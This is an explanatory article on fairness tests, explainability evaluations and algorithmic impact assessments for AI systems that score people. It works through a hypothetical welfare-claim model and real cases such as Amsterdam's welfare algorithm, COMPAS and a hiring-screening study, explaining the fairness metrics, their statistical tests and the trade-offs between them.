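# Fairness testing, explainability evaluation and algorithmic impact assessments as risk tools for AI systems

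## What are fairness tests, explainability evaluations and impact assessments?

Fairness tests, explainability evaluations and algorithmic impact assessments are tools for judging whether an AI system that helps make decisions about people may harm them. Most of these systems score or rank people, for instance for a job, a loan or a welfare payment. A fairness test measures whether the system treats groups of people, or otherwise identical cases, differently. An explainability evaluation checks whether the reasons given for the system's outputs are true and useful to the people who receive them. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), begun before anyone uses the system, is a structured account of whom it could affect, how badly, and what the responsible organisation will do about it.

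### A city that scores benefit claims

A hypothetical city receives 10,000 claims for income support a year and has too few officials to look closely at each one, so it buys a model from a software company. The model uses about a dozen facts about each claim, such as income, savings, housing and earlier benefits, to give it a score between 0 and 1. Claims that score above 0.6 go to an official, who asks for bank statements, may call the claimant in for an interview, and then decides whether the claim stands. The city withholds payment in the meantime, typically for three weeks.

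The city is invented, but real cities have tried this. Amsterdam developed a very similar model, with 15 inputs and a cut-off of 0.56. Investigators who received its flags could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city ran the model on live applications in 2023 and shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the case in detail. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out riskier requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* reviews that model's effect on protected groups in the year to March 2025. DWP is now testing another model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit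 Reviews* (2026).

A fairness test on the imagined city's model would compare how it treats different people. The tester could compare the shares of women's and men's claims that the model flags, or check whether, among people whose claims were correct, it flags the foreign-born more often. The tester could also change only the claimant's sex in a single claim and see whether the score changes. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), sorts such comparisons into group fairness and individual fairness. It defines a fairness test as running software to find mismatches between its behaviour and the fairness condition it should meet. Someone must first choose that condition, and the choice is not a technical one. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly sent for investigation, because of the harm an unwarranted investigation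 can do to people.

Suppose the model gives one claim a score of 0.71, and the official's screen shows two reasons: a recent change of address and an irregular income. An explainability evaluation would have to establish whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that those two facts really produced the score. For example, it could test whether the score would have dropped if the claimant had not moved house. A list of reasons can look sensible without being faithful. The evaluator would also check whether the explanation is useful, since even a faithful one may leave the official no better at spotting a mistaken flag and the claimant unsure what to contest.

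It matters who receives the explanation. Amsterdam promised a tool that would show which data led to a label. By contrast, according to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who handles a referral gets no risk rating and does not learn that a model produced the referral. The department also mixes in referrals from a control group to guard against human bias. The employee therefore has no explanation to evaluate, though a claimant might still want one.

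An impact assessment of the imagined city's model would start earlier, before the city signed the contract. Assessors would first ask who could get hurt. A claimant with no savings may be unable to pay the rent during a three-week check, and someone who reads the local language poorly may miss the deadline for sending documents. Assessors would then ask how the city plans to address these harms. It might keep paying claimants during the check, give them a quick way to challenge a flag, or decide against using the model.

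### Scores, thresholds and four kinds of result

A model here is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, in this example old claims and what officials concluded about them. The score measures how closely a new claim resembles the old ones that turned out to be wrong. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the city acts.

Suppose 1,000 of the year's 10,000 claims contain an error and the model flags 1,500. Every claim falls into one of four cells.

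| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contains an error | 600 (true positives) | 400 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Claim is correct | 900 (false positives) | 8,100 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate, meaning the share of claims that contain an error, is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is 900 / 9,000, also 10%, so a claimant who did everything right has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. But 900 of the 1,500 flags the official receives are mistaken, which is 60%. The 10% and the 60% count the same 900 people with different denominators, and much of the argument about fair algorithms comes from people choosing different denominators.

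Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the city raises it to 0.7, the model might flag 800 claims, half of which contain an error. Wrongful checks fall from 900 to 400, but missed errors rise from 400 to 600. Missed errors can harm claimants as well as the treasury, because someone who receives too much may later have to pay it back. Amsterdam seems to have set its threshold too low. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff working without the model had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged too many people in the pilot, too many of them wrongly.

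A real city would also have less complete data than this table shows. Officials learn whether a claim contains an error only by investigating it, and they don't investigate most of the 8,500 unflagged claims. The split between 400 and 8,100 is therefore a guess, unless the city checks a random sample of the unflagged claims. Deciding that a claim "contains an error" also requires an official's judgement. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and a model trained on such labels can learn any bias in them.

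A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Leaving these attributes out of a model does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. None of the 15 inputs to Amsterdam's model named gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some inputs could correlate with those characteristics. In the imagined city, a history of frequent moves might stand in for foreign birth. To compare how the model treats different groups, a tester needs data on the protected attributes, even though the model is supposed to ignore them.

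### Risk, and who has to deal with it

A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. A less likely harm can be more severe. In the imagined city, 900 people a year with correct claims wait three weeks for their money. Suppose the official also wrongly rejects 18 of those claims. That affects only one correct claimant in 500, but losing the benefit altogether is far worse than waiting for it. If the city rates the severity of a delay at 1 and of a lost benefit at 50, the two harms score the same (900 × 1 = 18 × 50). They still need different remedies. Paying people during the check removes most of the harm from delay but does nothing about wrongful rejections, which call for a working appeal.

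Risk assessment usually follows a common sequence. The city identifies what could go wrong, then analyses each harm by estimating its likelihood and severity, which is where the false positive rate comes in. It evaluates the result against what it is prepared to accept, say a false positive rate of no more than 5%. It treats the risks that exceed the limit: raising the threshold to 0.7 would bring the rate down to 4.4%, at the price of more missed errors. And it monitors the system once it is running. (Strictly, standards such as ISO 31000 keep the word "assessment" for the first three steps and count treatment and monitoring as part of risk management more broadly.)

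Amsterdam's experience is a good reason for the monitoring step. Its first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, and most of that gap disappeared in testing. In the live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than people without Dutch citizenship, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

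More than one organisation can be responsible for the work. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the city is the deployer, which uses it. A full assessment needs the company's knowledge of how it trained the model and the city's knowledge of who its claimants are and how a three-week delay affects them. Combining the two is easier when a single body plays both roles, as Amsterdam did.

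### Where the tools came from

Chen and colleagues date serious research on fairness testing to the late 1960s, when psychometricians, who study mental and educational measurement, began to investigate whether educational tests were fair. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures provide an official test for adverse impact, a substantial disadvantage to a group from a procedure that need not mention the group. The guidelines are among the rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies compare the selection rates of racial, ethnic and sex groups, meaning the share of each group that gets the job or promotion. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer can still defend the procedure by showing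 that it is a valid way of choosing people for the job.

The guidelines' standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The commission plans to rescind them. National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for final action, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Anyone can still calculate the ratio of one group's selection rate to another's, whatever US employers are required to do about the result.

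Explainability research has a shorter history and grew out of the difficulty of understanding newer models. A scoring sheet that assigns points to each answer needs no separate explanation, but many of the machine-learning models that came into wide use in the 2010s predicted well while combining their inputs in ways that nobody could follow by reading them. Some researchers responded with feature attributions, which score each input's contribution to a particular output, and others then began to test whether those attributions were faithful. Other researchers built models that people can read directly. Amsterdam used one of these, an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from individual inputs and sometimes from pairs of them, so that staff can see what each one added to the score.

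Algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) derive from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, and privacy and data protection assessments later followed the same approach. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute, proposed a similar process for automated decisions by public agencies. An agency would assess its own system, let outside researchers review it, notify the public before acquiring it and invite comments. Governments would also give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use of a system.

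The data protection assessments that European law already required lacked much of this. Agencies did not share them with the public, and the process included no outside research review. Reisman and colleagues also wanted agencies to finish the assessment before committing to a system, while objections could still stop a purchase, and to assess donated systems too. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the system less visible to the city council. Canada's federal government has since made a questionnaire version mandatory, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calls for departments to complete it at the start of design and again before launch.

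### Two kinds of measurement and one process

Fairness tests and explainability evaluations both produce measurements. A fairness test might show a false positive rate of 10% for one group and 18% for another. An explainability evaluation might show that officials given explanations catch 30 of 100 mistaken flags, while officials without them catch 25. An AIA is a process that people in an organisation carry out. It should require measurements like these and lead someone to act on them, but the form itself guarantees neither. The imagined city could write "tested for bias: yes" without recording any rates, or record the 18% rate accurately without making anyone responsible for responding to it.

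*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) examines assessment practices in five older fields, including the environment, privacy and human rights, and warns that assessing impacts does not necessarily mean addressing harms. It describes an "impact" as a proxy for harm that an institution can record, and that can come to differ from what people experience. The paper emphasizes the relationship between whoever builds or runs the system and a forum, such as a regulator, with the power to demand changes.

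In Amsterdam the process did lead to action. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and a commitment to monitor the model closely during the pilot. The city stopped after measuring results it disliked. Yet the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still gives the result from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

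## How is a system tested for unequal outcomes between groups?

A group fairness test compares the rates at which a decision goes for or against members of each group. The tester then checks whether the difference is large enough to matter and too large to be explained by chance. Choosing which rate to compare is harder than the calculation, because the same model can pass on one rate and fail on another.

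### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses which decision to test. In the imagined city, the model flags some claims and an official rules on each flagged claim. Either decision could be unfair even if the other is fair. Suppose the city tests the flag, since a flag starts the three-week wait.

Then the tester picks the groups. Combinations of attributes, such as sex and birthplace, are worth checking because a model can produce poor outcomes for foreign-born women even when the figures for all women and for all foreign-born people look acceptable. But each further split leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the rates noisier.

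A test result applies only to the threshold used in the test. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers had a language model rate job applicants and tried pass marks of 3, 4 and 5. The sexes and races passed at nearly the same rates when the mark was 3, but the results varied with the mark. The city acts on scores above 0.6, so it should test at 0.6, and test again if it raises the threshold to 0.7.

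The sample should come from live claims if possible, since the bias in Amsterdam's system changed direction between testing and the pilot. Some measures require officials to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. If they check one in ten, each checked claim counts as ten in the totals.

### Four rates and the harms they capture

Suppose 2,000 of the city's 10,000 claims come from foreign-born people, and a thorough audit has established which claims contain errors.

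| | Foreign-born | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Claims with an error | 200 | 800 |
| Claims with an error that the model flags | 140 | 460 |
| Correct claims | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Correct claims that the model flags | 324 | 576 |

The tester can calculate four rates for each group from these counts.

| | Foreign-born | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of claims not flagged) | 1,536 / 2,000 = 76.8% | 6,964 / 8,000 = 87.1% |
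| False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 324 / 1,800 = 18% | 576 / 7,200 = 8% |
| True positive rate (share of claims with an error flagged) | 140 / 200 = 70% | 460 / 800 = 57.5% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 140 / 464 = 30.2% | 460 / 1,036 = 44.4% |

Selection-rate parity, also known as statistical or demographic parity, requires each group to receive the favourable outcome equally often. It detects unequal access to that outcome, whatever the reason. The tester doesn't need to know who deserved the outcome, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes the measure as widely used where no objectively correct answers exist. This is usually true of hiring, since nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The measure is a less natural standard for predictions about people's conduct, and Chouldechova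 (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found it difficult to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

Equal false positive rates protect people who did nothing wrong. In the table, a foreign-born claimant with a correct claim is more than twice as likely as a native-born one to face a check. Equal true positive rates matter for the people the model should find. Here the model misses more of the native-born claimants' errors, so more native-born claimants keep money they weren't owed or build up a debt to the city. In medical screening, where a flag leads to treatment, a low true positive rate would leave sick patients untreated. Researchers call the requirement that both rates match "equalized odds" or "error rate balance".

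Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires the same share of flags to be correct in both groups. Seven in ten flags on foreign-born claimants are mistaken, so the city is investigating them on weaker evidence. Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Among claims with a score of 0.7, the same share should contain an error in both groups, and a stricter version requires that share to be 70%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration an official has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group.

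A calibrated score can still give two groups unequal precision. Suppose every flagged claim scores either 0.7 or 0.9, and in both groups 70% of the flags at 0.7 and 90% of the flags at 0.9 are correct. If 80% of one group's flags are at 0.7 and 80% of the other's are at 0.9, precision is 74% for the first group and 86% for the second. The tester should therefore say whether the test covered calibration or precision.

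### The four-fifths rule and the role of chance

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the city it is 76.8 / 87.1, or 0.88, which is above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. Yet the model flags 23.2% of foreign-born claimants and 13.0% of native-born ones, so the foreign-born are 1.8 times as likely to face a check. When most people receive the favourable outcome, the impact ratio stays close to 1 even if one group receives the unfavourable outcome far more often.

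Raghavan and Kim (2026) call the rule a crude statistical measure that will often pick out practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do. (They add that it is not the legal definition of discrimination.) One source of crudeness is that the ratio takes no account of the number of people behind it. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.76, which fails. A significance test asks how easily a gap of this size could arise if the employer's procedure treated men and women alike. The usual statistic is

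z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p̂ is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p̂ is 88 / 200, or 0.44, the denominator comes to 0.070, and z is 0.12 / 0.070, or about 1.7. By convention a result counts as significant when z reaches 1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time, counting gaps in both directions. A z of 1.7 or more would turn up about 9% of the time, so this gap is not significant.

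With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same percentages, the ratio is still 0.76, but z is about 5.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries.

The smaller sample doesn't show that the procedure is fair, either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for women to a 26-point disadvantage, so the employer can conclude little from it. But very large samples make trivial gaps significant. Selection rates of 50% and 49% in two groups of 100,000 people give a z of about 4.5, though the ratio is 0.98. It therefore makes sense to look at both the ratio and the significance test, as the EEOC guidelines allow. A large difference may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the result is not significant, and a small one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Where numbers are too small to be reliable,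 the rule, as reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

### Testing many groups or many jobs

Even if a model is fair, a tester who runs one comparison at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one who runs 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The city could easily reach 20 comparisons by testing sex, age, birthplace and disability at several thresholds, and it would then probably find at least one apparent bias.

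The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits false alarms by applying a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows. For each comparison, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the system treated the groups alike, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the limits for the five ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the tester accepts the first three. The fourth would have counted as significant on its own, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04. The method aims to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the accepted results.

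In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) ran hundreds of these tests on a real system. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, machine-learning models scored their play, and those who scored above 0.5 were recommended. Recruiters were unlikely to give the others any further attention.

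Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90. The paper also reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, averaged over positions. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a pass too.

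Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was significant. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough data, meaning at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The researchers found adverse impact in 136 of these positions (17.6%) before correction for multiple testing and in 82 (10.6%) after it. If the models had treated everyone alike, a simple two-group comparison would have produced a z beyond 1.96 against Black applicants in about 19 of the 772 positions, so chance is a poor explanation for 136. A regulator looking into one employer is not running 772 tests, and the researchers suggest that the uncorrected figure may be just as relevant for enforcement.

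The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746. The other 974 were not tested, so their results are unknown. The 82 positions also received more applications than most. They drew 25.9% of the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, incorrectly gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.

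Pooling hid the problem because gaps in different jobs can cancel out. Stanford HAI illustrates this with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 1,000 applicants of each race for each job, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio, Black to white |
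|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.17 |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 | 560 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,160 of 2,000 | 0.95 |

A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit from the tool's favorable results for Black applicants to the warehouse job. US guidelines therefore apply the rule to each job separately, whereas New York City's official example for its bias audits appears to combine positions and even employers. Partial pooling also caused problems when Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed above 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

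The study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance at work. It therefore shows that selection rates were unequal, but not that the models made more mistakes about Black applicants, because testing for that requires knowing who could have done the job.

### Why the measures conflict

In the city's table, both groups have a base rate of 10%, so the problem is fixable in principle. If the software company equalised the true and false positive rates, selection rates and precision would match as well. They would not both match if the base rates differed, for example if errors were more common among foreign-born claimants because the form confuses people who read the local language poorly.

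Take a group with N claims and a base rate of p. It contains pN claims with errors, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If precision is PPV (positive predictive value), then for every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV mistaken ones. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives the false positive rate:

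FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova derived the conflict from this identity. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are equal and only p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the company delivers a better model, with a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, and the city runs it on 3,000 claims from each.

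| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 600 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 280 | 140 |
| Correct claims | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| False positive rate | 280 / 2,400 = 11.7% | 140 / 2,700 = 5.2% |

Honest claimants in the group with more errors are 2.25 times as likely to face a check, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. A more accurate model would shrink the gap between the groups' false positive rates but not the ratio. At a precision of 0.95, the rates would be about 0.9% and 0.4%. They would be equal only at a precision of 1, where both are zero.

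Selection-rate parity also conflicts with equal error rates. If a group's base rate is p, the model flags a share of the group equal to p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the flagged shares differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the model is no better than random selection at finding people with errors.

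Calibration also conflicts with selection-rate parity if parity has to hold at every threshold. When a given score means the same in both groups and both groups have the same distribution of scores, both must contain the same share of errors. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that any two of selection parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. It also shows that cleaning the data doesn't avoid the conflict, because removing all information about group membership, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything that could predict the outcome.

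### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out much of this in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

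Northpointe answered that the tool had equal precision, meaning that among defendants with high-risk scores, similar shares of each race went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues, also replying to ProPublica, found that the scores were calibrated. Other critics objected that ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk, and preferred a cut-off of 7.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Precision was about equal for the two groups, but their error rates differed widely and still differed at the higher cut-off. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and true positive rates are equal across the groups, the identity gives Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants at these base rates.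 The tool also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raises the ratio further.

Criminal history did not account for the whole gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio only to 1.7.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three requirements, which are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition (μ₁), and the same average score in both groups for people who don't (μ₀). All three can be met only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with μ₁ = 1 and μ₀ = 0. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × μ₁ + (1 − p) × μ₀,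 and therefore p/(1 − p) = μ₀/(1 − μ₁). If μ₁ is 0.7 and μ₀ is 0.1, the base rate has to be 25%, and the scores for a group with any other base rate fail one of the requirements. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

The theorems show why Northpointe could not have satisfied both standards, but they don't justify the one it chose. A company that aims for equal precision in groups with different base rates accepts unequal error rates, and it should still explain that choice to the defendants.

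### Choosing a measure, or settling for nearly equal

One answer is to choose the measure according to the harm, which for wrongful delay means comparing false positive rates. Chouldechova modelled a simple policy in which a high-risk score brings a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the gap between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The same formula applies to the city, where a wrongly flagged claimant waits 21 days for payment. The false positive rates in its first table were 18% for foreign-born claimants and 8% for native-born ones, so foreign-born claimants with correct claims wait an average of 2.1 days longer than their native-born counterparts.

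A flag sometimes helps the person flagged. Chouldechova mentions a score that US federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending, where a high-risk label may be a benefit. If the city responded to a flag by sending an adviser to correct the form, with no pause in payment, the people losing out would be those whose errors the model missed, so the true positive rate would matter more. If the city keeps paying people during the check, the difference in delay is zero under the formula, whatever the false positive rates are.

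Once the city has chosen a measure, it has to decide what to give up to meet it. In the COMPAS data, equalising false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant failing to flag about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. The law may not allow separate cut-offs.

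Another answer is to accept near-equality. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorems rule out exact equality, which practitioners seldom need, and that relaxing the requirement slightly makes many models acceptable on several measures at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the measures often conflicted less in practice than in theory. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to bring selection rates, error rates and precision as close to equality as possible at the same time. They reported little loss of performance.

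This seems right, but only to an extent that depends on the base rates and on what counts as "slight". Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. In the earlier example, the groups have base rates of 20% and 10%, and the true positive rate is 0.7 in both. If the city tolerates precision of 65% in one group and 55% in the other, the false positive rates become 9.4% and 6.4%, which narrows the gap between them from 6.5 points to 3. Many people would accept that trade-off. Equalising the false positive rates completely, at 8%, would put precision at 69% and 49%, a 20-point difference that is hard to call slight.

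The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS's designers and critics measured recorded reoffending, which misses the many offenders police never identify. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the figures available at the time. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's base rate looks higher than it is. The city would have the same problem if its officials had spent years checking foreign-born claimants more closely. Forcing the recorded rates to match does not solve this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

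### Reporting the result

The measures can conflict, so a report that gives only one may hide what the system's owner sacrificed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* therefore reports differences in selection rates and error rates for every system it evaluates, and adds the impact ratio and the loss of accuracy where it can. The city should also state the threshold, the dates of the sample, how it established which claims were correct, and how many comparisons it ran, including those that found nothing.

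The most useful thing the city could publish is the table of counts for each group. A claimants' organisation could use it to calculate the false positive rates of 18% and 8%, even if the city reported only an impact ratio of 0.88 in its press release.

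## How are individual decisions and language models tested for bias?

Group rates can match even if a system treats individuals unfairly. Suppose the city's model flagged one woman only because she was a woman and one man only because he was a man. The two decisions would cancel out when flag rates were compared. In a matched-case test, the tester looks for such decisions directly by changing the protected attribute in one case, or a signal of it such as a name, and checking whether the output changes. Software testers built tools to do this for models that take rows of data as input, and researchers now apply the same idea to language models, which generate text from a written prompt.

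### What counts as treating two people alike

Individual fairness means that similar people get similar results. Chen and colleagues express it as a formula:

D(result for i, result for j) ≤ d(i, j)

Here d measures how much persons i and j differ in ways that matter for the decision, and D measures how much their results differ. Choosing d is the hard part. If the city thinks a history of frequent moves is a good reason to check a claim, two claimants with different histories don't count as similar, and the model may score them differently. The same gap in scores is a violation if the city thinks moves are irrelevant.

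Whether a system passes also depends on whether the tester applies the formula to its scores or its flags. Two claims may score 0.595 and 0.605, but with a cut-off of 0.6, only the second goes to an official. Any cut-off separates some nearly identical people, so a tester who checks the flags should expect violations around 0.6, even if the scores pass.

A narrower rule, which Chen and colleagues call causal fairness, requires the same output for two cases that differ only in the protected attribute. The tester doesn't have to choose d, and the test is easy to run because it only involves changing one field and running the model again.

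Counterfactual fairness is more demanding. A person's result must be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group, allowing for everything else about them that would then have been different:

P(Ŷ(x, a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(x′, a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

In this formula, a is the person's actual group, x is the other information about them, and Ŷ is the model's output. The alternative group is a′, and x′ is what the other information would have been if the person had belonged to that group.

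### One claim, changed in two ways

Suppose a woman born abroad makes a claim, and she has had four addresses in three years. The city records her birthplace, but the model does not use it. The tester thinks she would have had only two addresses if she had been born locally, because new arrivals often start out in short-term rentals.

| | Birthplace | Addresses in three years | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
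| Actual claim | Abroad | 4 | 0.66 | Flagged |
| Only birthplace changed | Local | 4 | 0.66 | Flagged |
| Birthplace and addresses changed | Local | 2 | 0.58 | Not flagged |

Changing only the birthplace cannot affect the score, so the model would pass this test on all 10,000 claims despite its unequal false positive rates. The third row shows that the model violates counterfactual fairness, because her birthplace affects the score through her address history.

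That finding depends on an assumption about how many addresses the woman would have had, which nobody can verify. With three addresses, her score might be 0.62, and she would face a check either way. A tester should therefore try several plausible histories and publish the assumptions behind them. The test also doesn't settle whether the city may use address history at all. If frequent moves do predict errors, the city would still have to decide whether that justifies the extra checks on people born abroad.

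### Searching for cases that fail

A model with a dozen inputs that take ten values each has a trillion possible cases, so testers need a way to find the ones that fail. They also need a pass criterion, which software testers call an oracle. For matched cases, the criterion is that both versions of a case should get the same result. The tester does not have to know whether a claim contains an error, which saves the city the expense of a thorough audit.

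Themis, a 2017 tool, generates test cases by filling in the unprotected fields at random, then varies the protected attribute and reports how often the output changes. It also compares how often each group gets the favourable result across these cases. If 3,000 random cases produce no change, the tester can be 95% confident that the output would change in fewer than about 0.1% (3 / 3,000) of all the cases Themis could generate. Real claims may be very different from the generated cases, so this limit may not apply to them.

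Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Aequitas (2018) starts with a random search, then makes small changes to the ordinary fields of each failing case, on the hypothesis that failures cluster. Suppose one in 1,000 random cases fails, but one in ten cases near a known failure does. Testing 1,000 cases near known failures would then find about 100 failures, instead of the one expected from random sampling.

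Later tools use more targeted searches. ADF, which tests neural networks, calculates which small changes move a case towards the boundary between two results, where changing the person's group is most likely to change the decision. SG approximates the model with a decision tree and generates cases to cover the tree's paths. LIMI uses a generative model to keep its cases close to real data, because random values can describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of past benefit claims.

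Finding 5,000 failing cases does not show that failures are common, because these tools search where failures are likely. Most of them also change only the protected attribute, so they would find nothing in the city's model. The city could learn more by using them to vary address history.

### Questions with known answers, and replies without them

Testers have to change the words in a text because it has no birthplace field to change. Early tests often used templates, which are short sentences with a blank for different names or descriptions of people. Chen and colleagues describe another early test, in which researchers replaced "old" with "young" in a blogger's sentences to see whether software that rates sentiment would rate them differently.

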